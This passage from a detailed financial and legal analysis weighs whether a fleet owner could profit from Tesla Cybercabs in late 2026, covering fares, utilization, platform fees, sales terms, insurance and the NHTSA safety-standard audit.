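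The harm to fleet owners would depend on how Tesla dispatches rides. Suppose a passenger wants a $15 ride, and two Cybercabs are equally close, one belonging to Tesla and one to a fleet owner. If electricity and wear cost $3, Tesla makes $12 by sending its own car. If it sends the fleet owner's car and charges a hypothetical 20% platform fee, it makes $3. Tesla would make more by sending its own car every time, even if that car were a little farther away, as long as the passenger didn't cancel.

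Over a whole day the effect could be large. In a city with 100 Cybercabs owned by Tesla and 100 owned by fleets, all available 18 hours a day, passengers might need 80 cars at a time for twelve of those hours and 180 for the other six. If the system treats all the cars alike, each is busy about 57% of the time. If it fills Tesla's cars first, they are busy 87% of the time and the fleet owners' cars only 27%. The fleet owners then lose more than half their fares, even though passengers take the same number of rides.

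Tesla would have some reasons not to favor its own cars when assigning rides. Sending a car from farther away makes passengers wait longer, and fleet owners who can't fill their cars won't buy more of them. But a slight preference for Tesla's cars would be hard to detect, because each owner would see only the rides its own cars received.

A contract could address this by requiring Tesla to send the nearest suitable car and letting an auditor check the records, or by guaranteeing each car a minimum income. Tesla could also charge less for the car and take a larger share of the fares. In the example above, a 50% platform fee would earn Tesla $7.50 for sending the fleet owner's car, and Tesla would lose more whenever that car sat idle.

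Separate territories would be simpler. Tesla could keep Austin and Dallas for itself and sell Cybercabs for cities where it had no taxis of its own to favor. The fleet owner would then need a promise that Tesla wouldn't enter the city once it proved profitable.

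## Whether a fleet owner could make money

Four days after Tesla posted its form for fleet buyers, Fred Lambert, the editor of Electrek, warned readers not to fall for the offer. Lambert (2026), in *If a Tesla Cybercab fleet were profitable, Tesla wouldn't sell you one*, pointed out that Tesla builds the car, runs the network and decides how to split the fares. He argued that if a Cybercab made a lot of money, Tesla would have no reason to give that money to an outside owner.

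Lambert also recalled Musk's 2019 promise to Tesla owners that each car would earn up to $30,000 a year in gross profit. Customers paid up to $15,000 for the self-driving software on the promise of taxi income that never came. Lambert concluded in the Electrek article that companies pass risk on to others and keep the machines that make money.

### Testing the argument

Lambert's argument does not hold for every vehicle sale, since haulers earn a living with trucks they buy from truck makers. It is much stronger for Cybercabs, provided Tesla can do everything a buyer can do at no greater cost. Truck makers usually have no hauling business of their own, but Tesla already has a taxi service, an app and passengers, so it could immediately put the same car to the same use.

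Tesla can raise the money even though its profits are thin. 苏 reported that its net income fell 43% to $787 million in the third quarter. Dow (2026), in *Tesla takes on $30 billion in credit as it approaches unprofitability*, reported that Tesla had opened $30 billion in lines of credit with Citi and Wells Fargo. At list price, 100,000 Cybercabs would use up a tenth of that.

Against Lambert's argument, a shortage of depots or local staff may limit growth more than a shortage of money does, for the reasons Axios gave. Suppose Tesla could run 500 Cybercabs in a city from its existing depots, and a local company with a good site could run 200 more. Tesla would do better to take a share of the fares from those 200 cars than not to build them, even if each one made its owner a healthy profit. The same applies if local companies can hire and manage cleaners better than Tesla can.

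At the end of 2026, the case for Tesla selling profitable Cybercabs rather than running them itself is fairly weak. Musk says safety limits the service, and Tesla seems to have had hundreds of registered Cybercabs not yet in service in November, so it was not short of cars or of money to build them. If Tesla were launching in dozens of cities at once, a shortage of depots could well limit its expansion, and selling the cars would make more sense.

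Some evidence also suggests that Tesla's staff expected modest returns. Futurism's *Loss Leader*, which drew on reporting by The Information, describes an internal analysis suggesting that the Cybercab was unlikely to sell well or become profitable. Rohan Patel, a former Tesla executive, said that lots of Tesla's modeling showed a slow payback. That work predates the car's launch, price and fares, so it is weak evidence of how Cybercabs are doing now.

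Lambert's argument is strongest against the $30,000-a-year promise. It doesn't rule out an ordinary return, such as 10% a year on the price of the car, because Tesla might be willing to leave that much to a buyer who supplied the cash and took the risk. The size of the profit depends partly on how quickly the car loses value.

### Two companies that lost money on Teslas

MisterGreen, a Dutch leasing company, bet its whole business on Tesla. On its website, it described a fleet of 5,000 Teslas "ready to be awakened into robotaxis" once the technology and the law allowed it. It invited others to build robotaxi companies with its cars, and in the meantime it leased the cars to drivers.

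The software never came, and Tesla kept cutting the price of new cars, which lowered the value of used ones. MisterGreen wrote €41.3 million off the value of its fleet in 2023, or roughly €8,000 to €9,000 a car. The following year, it stopped paying interest to bondholders who had lent it more than €20 million, according to NL Times' *Tesla leasing firm in crisis after losing €41.3 million in value* (2025). An auditor refused to give an opinion on its accounts.

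Lambert says MisterGreen went bankrupt in December 2025. newmobility.news' *Tesla residual values sink Dutch single-brand leasing firm MisterGreen* (2025) instead says the company was winding down, and had sold its cars and leases to two other leasing firms because it found no buyer willing to take on its debts. MisterGreen's *Important Announcement* told Dutch customers only that it had sold their leases and would focus on "new strategic initiatives." newmobility.news expected the company's lenders to lose money, both the private investors and the banks ING and ABN Amro.

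Hertz, the American car rental company, made a similar bet on a larger scale. In 2021 it announced plans to buy 100,000 Teslas. By October 2023 it had about 35,000, according to Questrom Insights. In January 2024 it said it would sell 20,000 electric cars, a third of its US electric fleet, because of weak demand and high repair costs, as Fortune (2024) reported. Hertz (2024) recorded $245 million of depreciation on those cars for the last quarter of 2023.

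Three months later Hertz raised the number of electric cars it planned to sell to 30,000 and took another $195 million charge, which Fortune (2024) attributed partly to Tesla slashing its prices. The two charges together come to about $14,700 per car. Most of Hertz's electric fleet was Teslas, though the cars it planned to sell included other makes.

Price cuts that help Tesla sell new cars hurt anyone who already owns many Teslas. *Tesla is rushing to give angry European rental companies big discounts* (Hogg, 2024) reported that leasing and rental companies were furious about the sudden cuts. The discounts show that big customers have some bargaining power when Tesla wants their next order.

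Neither company ran taxis, so the comparison is limited. Rental and leasing firms plan to sell their cars while the cars still have substantial value, so a fall in used prices hurts them directly. A taxi owner can wear the car out and recover its cost from fares. But Hertz could sell an unwanted Tesla to anyone with a driver's license, while a Cybercab works only inside Tesla's service areas, and under the personal-use terms its owner needs Tesla's permission to sell it. A careful buyer should probably assume that a Cybercab has no resale value.

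### The formula

A fleet owner's profit on one car is its share of the fares minus the cost of owning and running the car:

Yearly profit = (1 − platform fee) × fare per paid mile × paid miles − (loss of value + subscription + insurance + servicing + electricity)

Paid miles are the miles driven with a paying passenger aboard. A car's paid miles per year equal its daily miles times 365, times the share of miles that are paid. A car that drives 100 miles a day, 40 of them empty, has a paid share of 60% and drives 21,900 paid miles a year.

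The formula leaves out loan interest, sales tax and the pay of whoever manages the fleet. At a 6% loan rate, interest on a $29,990 car would average about $900 a year as the owner pays down the debt.

### Fares

Tesla's fares have changed a lot. In June 2025 it charged a flat introductory fare of $4.20 in Austin. By March 2026 a ride there cost $3 plus $1.40 a mile, according to ThePricer. When the Cybercab went into service in September, a ride in one cost $7.77, about 35% less than the $12.10 charged for the same trip in a Model Y, as Schock (2026) reported in *Tesla Cybercab startet in Austin*.

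At the Model Y's rates, a $12.10 trip is 6.5 miles long, which works out to $1.86 a mile in the Model Y and about $1.20 in the Cybercab. A few days later, a Tesla enthusiast paid $1.41 a mile for a Cybercab ride in heavy traffic, according to Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi vs. Uber*. Although these are single trips, they are the best guide to what a Cybercab earned per mile in the autumn of 2026.

Tesla charged much more per mile in the San Francisco Bay Area. Obi (2026), a company that compares ride prices, found that Tesla's fares there averaged $3.20 a mile ($1.99 per kilometer) and that its rides rarely cost more than $10. Short rides raise the average fare per mile because the fixed part of the fare is spread over less distance. Those cars also had a supervising driver, and an owner can't run a Cybercab in California, so the Bay Area fares are not useful for estimating a Texas fleet's revenue.

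### Daily miles and paid share

Tesla's Texas fleet averaged roughly 80 miles a day per registered car in the autumn, including cars that hadn't started work. Waymo gives a better idea of what a mature service can do. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo averaged 3.90 million miles a week without a human driver in the second quarter of 2026. Live in the Future put Waymo's fleet at 3,000 cars at about that time. That works out to 186 miles a day per car, or somewhat fewer if the fleet had already grown.

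No robotaxi company publishes its paid share of miles, meaning the share driven with a paying passenger, but Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate. At the 500,000 rides a week reported in Live in the Future, Waymo's cars drove about 7.8 miles per paid ride. The paid share was therefore 51% if the average passenger traveled 4 miles, or 71% if the average was 5.5 miles. The cases below use 50%, 60% and 70% to cover this range.

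*Robotaxi Profitability Hinges on Utilization*, by the research firm Sacra, estimates that Waymo's utilization is about 35% and would have to rise toward 55% for the company to become fully profitable. Sacra lists empty miles as a separate problem, so the 35% probably measures how much of the time the cars are busy and can't be used as the share of miles that are paid. The estimate does show that driving a car 186 miles a day doesn't guarantee a profit, at least for a company with expensive cars and a large engineering staff.

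### Three cases

The cases use the personal-use price and subscription because Tesla has not published either for fleets. A taxi could easily cost Tesla more to support than a private car. Muller (2026) reported in *Tesla's Cybercab* that the $299 monthly subscription covers routine maintenance and tires. A taxi would wear out several sets of tires before a commuter's car wore out its first.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
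| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fare per paid mile | $1.20 | $1.41 | $1.86 | Schock; Basenor; Model Y rates on a 6.5-mile trip |
| Miles a day | 80 | 130 | 186 | Tesla's autumn average; assumed; Waymo's average |
| Paid share of miles | 50% | 60% | 70% | Assumed |
| Platform fee | 20% | 20% | 20% | Assumed |
| Loss of value per year | $9,997 | $7,498 | $5,998 | $29,990 spread over an assumed 3, 4 or 5 years, with no resale value |
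| Subscription | $3,588 | $3,588 | $3,588 | Personal-use price |
| Insurance | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | Assumed |
| Servicing | $7,300 | $7,300 | $7,300 | Assumed, $20 a day |
| Electricity | $1,168 | $1,898 | $2,716 | Assumed, 4 cents a mile |

The insurance figure is the least certain. Tesla makes private owners buy their own policies, and Muller found it unclear which insurers would cover a privately owned driverless car. The electricity figure is more certain. Based on its battery and range, the Cybercab uses about a sixth of a kilowatt-hour per mile, which costs a little over 3 cents at an assumed 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The figure adds a fraction of a cent for charging losses and air conditioning.

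| Result per car, per year | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paid miles | 14,600 | 28,470 | 47,523 |
| Total fares | $17,520 | $40,143 | $88,393 |
| Owner's share of fares | $14,016 | $32,114 | $70,714 |
| Total costs | $27,053 | $25,284 | $24,602 |
| Profit or loss | −$13,037 | $6,830 | $46,112 |
| Highest platform fee at which the owner breaks even | None | 37% | 72% |

In the middle case, the owner gets back the price of the car over four years and makes another 23% of that price each year, before interest. A company with twenty cars would be a decent but very risky small business, making about $137,000 a year before paying its manager and lender.

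The fares in the high case come to $242 a day, less than the roughly $324 a day that Live in the Future estimated a Waymo brings in, based on revenue figures from Sacra. Waymo charges more, though, averaging $19.69 a ride in the Bay Area, according to ThePricer. For a Cybercab to match the high case, Tesla would have to charge its old Model Y rates and keep its cars as busy as Waymo's.

Lambert's argument is strongest if a Cybercab costs $29,990 and makes $46,112 a year. The car would then pay for itself in about eight months, and Tesla would be foolish to sell it on those terms. Tesla would instead keep the car, charge far more for it or take a much larger platform fee.

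Optimists have projected large fortunes by assuming that owners reinvest their profits in more cars. Tesla North's *Tesla Cybercab Math* (2026) describes a model by the analyst Cern Basher in which $6,000 in savings grows into more than 300 Cybercabs within three years. The buyer puts $5,000 down on one car, borrows the rest at 6%, and reinvests all the profit. The headline figure is $285,000 a month, or at most $950 a car. If that is profit, each car earns at most $11,400 a year, which is not hugely above the middle case.

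The weakness in Basher's plan is the compounding, which needs the three-hundredth car to be as busy as the first, in the same few cities, even if other readers of the article follow the same plan. Tesla North calls his assumption that each car is in use 30% of the time conservative, but Sacra's estimate for Waymo is only a little higher, after Waymo spent years building up its ridership.

### The highest fee an owner could pay

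An owner breaks even when its share of the fares equals its costs, so the highest platform fee it can afford is:

Break-even fee = 1 − (total costs ÷ total fares)

In the middle case, the owner would break even if Tesla's fee were 37% of fares, which is 1 − ($25,284 in costs ÷ $40,143 in fares). In the low case, costs exceed fares, and the owner would lose $9,533 a year even if Tesla charged no fee.

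If the car averages 80 miles a day, as Tesla's Texas cars did in the autumn, and the middle case's other assumptions stay the same, the owner loses about $4,800 a year with a 20% fee. The break-even fee falls to less than 1%. With the fee at 20%, the car needs about 101 miles a day to break even. Tesla's average will probably rise as it puts its newly registered cars into service, but a buyer in December 2026 would bear the risk that it doesn't.

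The next table changes one input at a time in the middle case, which has a profit of $6,830. The ranges for the platform fee, servicing and insurance are assumptions.

| Input | Worse value | Profit | Better value | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miles a day | 80 | −$4,800 | 186 | $19,800 |
| Fare per paid mile | $1.20 | $2,000 | $1.86 | $17,100 |
| Paid share of miles | 50% | $1,500 | 70% | $12,200 |
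| Platform fee | 30% | $2,800 | 10% | $10,800 |
| Servicing per day | $30 | $3,200 | $10 | $10,500 |
| Insurance per year | $7,500 | $4,300 | $2,500 | $9,300 |
| Life of the car | 3 years | $4,300 | 5 years | $8,300 |

Daily mileage affects the owner's profit most, mainly because it is so uncertain. The fare and the paid share matter slightly more than mileage when each changes by the same percentage. A 10% drop in either costs the owner about $3,200 a year, nearly half its profit.

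The price of the car has little effect on the owner's profit. A $5,000 discount would add $1,250 a year in the middle case, about as much as driving five more miles a day. A fleet buyer with some bargaining power would do better to negotiate a lower platform fee and a guaranteed amount of work first.

### If Tesla cuts fares or adds cars

Tesla largely controls the inputs that matter most. It sets the fares on its own service, and the Cybercab's launch showed how far it is willing to cut them. In the middle case, if Tesla cut fares by another 35% and passengers took no more rides, the fare would drop to about 92 cents a mile and the owner's $6,830 profit would become a loss of about $4,400.

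Lower fares should attract more passengers, but the car would need to drive about 160 miles a day to break even at the new fare. To earn as much as it did before, it would need to drive 207 miles a day, which is more than a Waymo drives.

Adding cars could hurt owners just as much, even if fares didn't change. If Tesla put a third more Cybercabs into a city and the number of rides stayed the same, each car would drive a quarter fewer miles. The middle-case car would drop from 130 miles a day to about 98 and lose roughly $700 a year. This assumes Tesla spreads the rides evenly, and an owner would do worse if Tesla sent its own cars first.

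Tesla can add capacity quickly. Lambert reported that its driverless mileage in Austin rose 30% in a single week in October, to 438,000 miles. No fleet owner could respond to such an increase by selling a few cars, especially if Tesla had to approve each sale.

Adding cars to a small fleet can help the owners of the existing ones, because some passengers give up when waits are long. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) reported on Obi's study of nearly 95,000 Bay Area rides, from a period when Tesla had about 156 cars there and Waymo had roughly 1,000. In a new city, the first few hundred extra cars might attract enough passengers to keep every car busier. Beyond that, the cars mostly compete with each other for passengers.

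Tesla could also raise the platform fee after the owner has paid for the cars. In the middle case, a sensible owner would not buy a Cybercab if the fee were above 37%. But once it has spent $29,990 on a car with no resale value, it will keep the car running as long as its share of the fares covers the subscription, insurance, servicing and electricity, which come to $17,786 a year. It would therefore accept a fee of up to about 56%, even though it would never get its money back.

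Tesla has less reason to protect fleet owners' profits if it plans to keep most of the cars and doesn't need repeat buyers. A buyer would therefore need a contract that guaranteed a minimum income and fixed the platform fee for the life of the car. Without those terms, a forecast based on today's fares and a 20% fee is only a guess about what Tesla will decide later.

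## What the sales terms let an owner do

The only known Cybercab contracts are the ones Tesla sent to invited private buyers in November 2026, and they promise neither income nor fixed fees. Muller, who obtained the initial agreements for Axios, found that Tesla keeps "extraordinary control" over the car after selling it. Tesla wrote the agreements for people who want a car for themselves, so they are a poor guide to what a fleet would pay. They are more useful for judging what Tesla wants to control, and its lawyers would probably start from the same clauses in a commercial contract.

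### What the buyer pays for

The non-refundable $1,000 deposit on the $29,990 car reserves a December delivery window, but Tesla doesn't guarantee the date, according to TechSpot's *Tesla is selling the Cybercab to private buyers* (2026). A private buyer can probably live with a delay, but a company that had rented a depot and hired cleaners for twenty cars would be paying for both while it waited.

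The $299 monthly Autonomy Subscription covers maintenance, tires, the driving software, connectivity, roadside assistance and windshield replacements, Muller reported. EconoTimes' *Tesla Puts Cybercab Ownership Behind a $299 Monthly Subscription* (2026) also lists remote support. The owner still pays for registration, insurance, parking, charging and cleaning.

Full Self-Driving costs $99 a month on Tesla's other models, and an owner who cancels it can still drive the car by hand. Cybercab owners can't do that, and Tesla can raise their fee with 30 days' notice. TechSpot reported that Tesla treats owners who keep using the service after a rule change as having agreed to it. Tesla also gives no refund for the rest of the month if an owner cancels or if Tesla cuts off access. An owner who won't pay a higher fee therefore has to stop using the car, which costs $29,990.

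Musk thinks the $299 monthly fee is too high and has said it should be $115, or closer to $99. EconoTimes reported that he was comparing it with what other Tesla owners pay for Full Self-Driving and connectivity. His comparison leaves out tires, which the $299 covers but those owners buy themselves. At $115 a month, an owner would save $2,208 a year, enough to raise a fleet owner's profit by about a third in the middle case. But Musk's posts on X don't change what a buyer owes, and Tesla's order page still listed $299 after his remark.

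### Where the car can go and who can use it

A privately owned Cybercab may drive only within service areas in eight cities in Texas and Florida, and Tesla can change their boundaries. According to EconoTimes, the map for private owners may also differ from the one Tesla's own taxis use, so a street open to a Robotaxi may be closed to a customer's car. If a boundary change left an owner's house outside the service area, the car could no longer drive itself home. None of the terms reported so far oblige Tesla to buy the car back.

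Tesla has good reasons to keep this power. It may need to close a district quickly after a crash, and it may not want private cars getting stuck where its staff can't easily reach them. But a boundary change could do far more harm to a company than to a commuter, because the company's depot has to stay inside the service area until the lease ends.

Owners generally can't lend the car to anyone unless they ride along, although Tesla can approve exceptions through its app. The car has two seats, so an owner can bring only one guest. Muller found it unclear whether an owner could send the car alone to pick up a spouse or a teenager. Tesla may want to stop people from running unofficial taxi services and calling it lending. A fleet contract would have to drop the ride-along requirement, because a fleet owner would break it on almost every paid trip.

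Reports differ on whether Tesla lets owners earn money with their Cybercabs. TechSpot says the terms rule out ride-hailing, delivery work and use on Tesla's own network. Muller says owners need Tesla's authorization. EconoTimes agrees and adds that this rule also covers outside ride-hailing, delivery and rental platforms. Muller is more likely to be right, because she had the agreements and EconoTimes describes them the same way.

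The difference hardly matters for now, because Tesla has not announced that it has authorized anyone. TechSpot reported that Elluswamy, Tesla's AI chief, has suggested that customers' cars might be allowed to join the network in the second quarter of 2027. If Muller is right, Tesla could then let a company enter the taxi business by giving it permission under their existing contract.

### Resale and remote disabling

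An owner who sells or transfers a Cybercab without Tesla's permission owes a penalty of at least $50,000, and Tesla can disable the car remotely. The penalty is much larger than the car's price of $29,990.

Tesla probably wants to stop buyers from reselling the first few cars at a profit. It also has a legitimate interest in knowing who is responsible for each car, so that it can bill them and reach them in a recall. American courts often refuse to enforce a penalty far above the seller's real loss, so they might not uphold the $50,000 penalty. But Tesla could disable the car without going to court, and the owner would then have to sue to get it running again.

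Potter reported that Tesla can also suspend the driving features if the owner breaks the subscription agreement. Klender (2026) wrote in *Tesla Cybercab ownership will come with plenty of strings attached* that the restrictions "redefine what 'owning' the vehicle actually means." A fleet owner's position may be closest to that of a franchisee, who pays for the premises and equipment but can lose the business by breaking the franchisor's rules.

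### Who pays after a crash

Muller found it unclear how Tesla and the owner, who has to buy the insurance, would divide liability after a crash.

For its ordinary cars, Tesla tells subscribers to Full Self-Driving (Supervised) that they are always responsible for operating the vehicle safely. The subscription agreement requires arbitration and limits Tesla's reimbursement in a dispute to one monthly payment. Making the driver responsible can make sense when a person at the wheel can take over, but a Cybercab owner can't do that and may not be in the car when it crashes.

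If a Cybercab hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue both the owner and Tesla. A contract between the owner and Tesla can't remove that right, because the cyclist never signed it. The owner's insurer might pay the claim and then try to recover the money from Tesla, which is called subrogation. *Insuring the In-Between*, a guide from the insurance comparison site The Zebra, explains that claims involving self-driving cars can take longer because each party has a financial incentive to present the data in a way that limits what it owes.

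Everyone would know that the software was driving a Cybercab, which would remove the common argument over whether a person or the software was in control. The parties could still argue about whether the software misjudged the cyclist or the owner had left a camera dirty, and Tesla would probably hold most of the evidence.

Texas's 2017 automated-vehicle law treats the owner of the driving system as the car's operator, but only for compliance with traffic laws. A Cybercab buyer owns the car but only subscribes to the software, so Tesla would probably be responsible if the car ran a red light. The law doesn't settle who pays if the car injures a cyclist. Tesla acknowledges in its self-driving agreement for the United Arab Emirates that it has mandatory liability for defects in the vehicle and its software. American product liability law also lets injured people sue manufacturers over defects,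 though they may have to prove that the software was defective.

### What insurers are offering

Insurers haven't settled what kind of policy a driverless car needs. In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Evolving Auto Insurance Market*, a discussion published by the investment bank William Blair, one speaker called it a "classic mistake" to force the risk into an existing category such as auto, general or product liability.

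PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) reports that Allianz Partners will provide both fleet and product liability insurance for Waymo's launches in London and Munich. Having one insurer for both should reduce disputes after a crash. If Tesla sold Cybercabs to a fleet owner, the owner would normally buy the fleet policy and Tesla would carry the product liability insurance, so two insurers could each try to make the other pay.

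Scott (2026) reported in *Roamly Targets Tesla* that Roamly, a specialty insurer, announced a policy for private Cybercabs on November 18, the day Muller's article appeared. Roamly will use data from Tesla's systems, so owners won't have to install a tracking device. Scott doesn't give a price or explain how Roamly and Tesla would divide liability.

Roamly's published price for insuring Tesla's ordinary cars is $0.31 for each mile driven with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), while miles driven by hand stay on the owner's existing policy. The rate suggests that a Cybercab could be expensive to insure, though it isn't a quote for a driverless taxi. At that rate, insuring a Cybercab that drives 130 miles a day, as in the middle case, would cost about $14,700 a year. The middle case assumed $5,000, so its $6,830 profit would become a loss of about $2,900. The owner would break even if insurance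 cost about 25 cents a mile.

The price of insurance could well fall. Roamly (2026) announced in April that its commercial policy for Tesla fleets would cost 50% less whenever the software was driving, and PYMNTS reported that Lemonade, another insurer, gives Tesla drivers a similar discount per mile. But both discounts apply to cars with a person ready to take over, and a taxi also carries paying passengers who can sue if they are hurt.

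Fleet owners that expand beyond Texas may need much more insurance. *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance* (Smith, 2026), a report for Connecticut's legislature, counted 38 states whose laws specifically address liability coverage for operating or testing autonomous vehicles. PYMNTS reported minimums ranging from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California. Smith found that many states accept self-insurance, deposits or surety bonds (third-party guarantees) instead of a policy. Those alternatives are far more practical for Tesla, which has billions in cash, than for a company with twenty cars.

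### What a fleet owner would need in the contract

A commercial contract would have to change most of the November terms. The last column lists the terms a cautious buyer would ask for, none of which Tesla has offered.

| Subject | November terms for private owners | What a fleet owner would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earning money | Only with Tesla's authorization | Permission for the life of the car, which Tesla can withdraw only for serious, listed violations |
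| Fees | Tesla can raise the subscription with 30 days' notice | A fixed subscription and platform fee, or increases tied to Tesla's costs |
| Access to rides | No promise | A minimum number of paid miles, or permission to use other platforms |
| Service area | Tesla can change it | A promise to keep the depot inside it, or to buy the cars back |
| Maintenance | Included in the subscription | The same cover at taxi mileage |
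| Resale | Only with permission, with a penalty of at least $50,000 | The right to sell to any buyer who meets published conditions |
| Suspension | No refund for the rest of the month | No fees while the cars are stopped, plus compensation for fixed costs |
| Crashes | The owner buys insurance, and the division of blame is unclear | Tesla pays for software failures, the owner for poor servicing, and both can see the data |

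Maintenance matters because a taxi in the middle case drives about 47,000 miles a year. Tesla already excludes taxis, rideshare cars and delivery vehicles from a service package included with some of its more expensive models. It could easily apply the same exclusion to the Cybercab's maintenance.

### Fees and access to rides

A fleet owner would want to know its costs for at least four or five years, while Tesla wants to be able to change a new product's price as it learns what the service costs to provide. Tying the fee to Tesla's costs would be a reasonable compromise, and Tesla already does this in its Irish agreement for supervised self-driving. Under that agreement, Tesla can change the fee only to reflect net changes in its costs, must give at least a month's notice, and must refund the unused part of a prepaid subscription when a customer cancels over a price increase. A fleet owner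 would also need a way to check those costs, because only Tesla knows them.

The buyer should also keep its own signed copy of the contract. Electrek (2026) reported in June that Tesla had added the word "supervised" to Full Self-Driving purchase agreements that customers had already signed between 2016 and early 2024. One customer found the change when he looked up his 2019 agreement to build a case for a refund. Some owners could no longer open the original. A fleet contract should make any change invalid unless both sides sign it.

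The right to earn money with the cars is worth little to an owner if Tesla doesn't send them passengers. Tesla may refuse to guarantee an income, since it would then take on the risk it sold the cars to avoid. It could instead let the owner use another platform, such as Uber, when Tesla's app brings in too few paid rides. In the middle case, a car needs about 61 paid miles a day to break even, so the contract could allow this for any car that averages less than that for a month.

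Musk would probably dislike this clause, but if he is right that more people will want rides than Tesla can serve, it would almost never take effect and would cost Tesla very little. If Tesla refused it, that would suggest the company was less sure of demand than Musk sounds.

### Suspensions and resale

Compensation for suspensions is harder to get right. If Tesla stopped a twenty-car fleet for 30 days, the owner would lose about $38,000 in the middle case, after savings on electricity and servicing. That is more than a quarter of the fleet's yearly profit. If Tesla copied the limit from its ordinary self-driving agreement and refunded one month's subscription per car, the owner would get $5,980.

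Tesla should stop its cars as soon as it suspects a dangerous fault, but it might hesitate if it had to compensate thousands of fleet owners in full for each day's lost fares. It would be safer for Tesla to waive the subscription and cover only loan payments, insurance and depot rent, starting after the first few days. The owner would still lose its profit for the month but would be much less likely to go bankrupt. Tesla would owe nothing if it stopped the cars because the owner had neglected them.

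Resale rights matter most to the owner's lender. A bank that finances a car normally expects to seize and sell it if the borrower stops paying. A bank that seized Cybercabs might need Tesla's permission to sell them, and the next owner would need an active subscription before the cars could move.

Without some promise from Tesla, a bank would probably want the owner's house or other business assets as security for a loan. Tesla could fix this fairly cheaply by approving lenders in advance and promising to activate the cars for any qualified buyer. It could also agree to buy the cars back at a set price. A guaranteed $6,000 after four years would add $1,500 a year to the owner's profit in the middle case.

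## Whether the cars can lawfully run, and how many can be built

Even a good contract would be worth little to a fleet owner if regulators took the cars off the road or Tesla couldn't build enough of them. In December 2026, both the cars' legal status and the number Tesla could build were still unsettled.

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes. Under this system, called self-certification, the government doesn't approve a new model before it goes on sale. NHTSA checks afterward, and says it investigates when certified vehicles appear not to comply.

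Showing compliance is harder for the Cybercab than for an ordinary sedan because several standards describe equipment for a human driver. Rivers (2026) points out in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that, under the brake standard, the service brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control." A car with no pedal would break this rule even if it stopped perfectly every time.

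In a 2016 letter to Google, NHTSA accepted that software could count as the driver under some standards, but said it would have to rewrite the foot-control rule before a car without a pedal could comply. It was still working on that in September 2026. NHTSA said it had begun eight rulemakings over the previous year, including ones on brake pedals, windshield wipers, lighting and mirrors, and that the existing standards remained in force until it finished.

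### The federal audit

NHTSA opened an investigation (an Audit Query) on September 3, the day Cybercabs began carrying passengers in Austin. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (NHTSA, 2026), the one-page document that opened the case, estimates that the investigation covers 1,000 cars. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's stock fell nearly 6% the next day, wiping out its gains from excitement about the launch.

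Tesla had told NHTSA that the Cybercab complies with all applicable standards, but that claim may depend heavily on which standards Tesla counted as applicable. The agency wants to know how far the certification relied on Tesla deciding that some standards don't apply to a car without a driver.

A week later the agency sent Tesla 21 requests for information. NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026) asks which standards Tesla certified the car to, how it showed compliance with each, and whether it has any evidence that the car doesn't comply. Other requests cover the number of cars, where Tesla plans to run them and how it plans to expand. Several concern specific equipment, such as mirrors and a turn signal that cancels when the steering wheel turns back.

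The order appears to anticipate two arguments Tesla might make.

- **The standard doesn't apply.** Tesla could say that a rule about foot brakes assumes a driver with feet, so it has no bearing on a car that drives itself. The order asks Tesla to list every passenger-car standard it considers inapplicable and give its reasons. This argument has common sense behind it, but the brake rule makes no exception for driverless cars, and NHTSA's 2016 letter is against it.
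- **The car complied when Tesla tested it.** Tesla could have attached a temporary steering wheel and pedals, certified the car with them on, and then taken them off. The order asks whether it did. Federal law also forbids manufacturers from disabling required safety equipment, so the order asks how removing the controls would be legal.

Tesla has not said publicly which argument it relies on, and it could use different arguments for different standards. Potter mentions a hidden joystick control in the Cybercab, which may be relevant to the second argument.

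Tesla had to answer under oath by September 30. It asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until October 30. Tesla met that deadline, Rivers reported, but its public filing has only one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." A fleet buyer therefore can't judge the strength of Tesla's legal position unless Tesla shares the answers privately. Companies often keep technical data from competitors, so the secrecy isn't evidence that the answers are bad.

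Fines for an incomplete or untruthful answer run to $27,874 a day, or about $10 million for a full year, which wouldn't worry Tesla much. The criminal penalties for falsifying or withholding information are more serious, with up to 15 years in prison.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026) reported on October 23 that NHTSA had not announced finding a violation. The investigation was still open on December 3, according to Levin, so Tesla was preparing to sell its first Cybercabs before NHTSA had decided whether it legally could.

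NHTSA is also considering a petition alleging that Tesla's Model Y and Cybercab taxis speed past schools (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petitioner sent links to three videos, and the agency listed no crashes or injuries. In October it began deciding whether to grant the petition and investigate. Tesla could probably fix a speeding problem with a software update, so this is a smaller threat to the Cybercab than the missing pedal.

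### Why Tesla didn't ask for an exemption

A carmaker whose vehicle can't meet a standard can ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption. It generally has to show that the vehicle is about as safe as one that complies. The exemption lets it build and sell up to 2,500 of the vehicles a year.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, took this route after first trying Tesla's current one. It certified its own vehicle, which also lacks human controls, in July 2022. NHTSA opened an investigation in March 2023 and asked Zoox the same question about process and data that it is now asking Tesla (Gear Live, 2026). The standoff lasted about two years, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). Zoox then agreed to seek an exemption and to stop saying that its purpose-built vehicles met the standards.

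NHTSA simplified the exemption application process in 2025, and Zoox was the first company to get an exemption under the new process. Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, dates the approval to July 2026. The exemption cleared the way for Zoox to charge passengers, four years after the company first certified the vehicle.

The cap of 2,500 vehicles a year is much less of a problem for Zoox than it would be for Tesla. A company that runs its own taxis in a few cities can grow for quite a while within that limit. Tesla would reach it in about a week at its stated capacity of 125,000 Cybercabs a year. If Tesla kept 90% of those 2,500 cars, a rough reading of Musk's "vast majority", 250 would be left for all outside buyers in the country.

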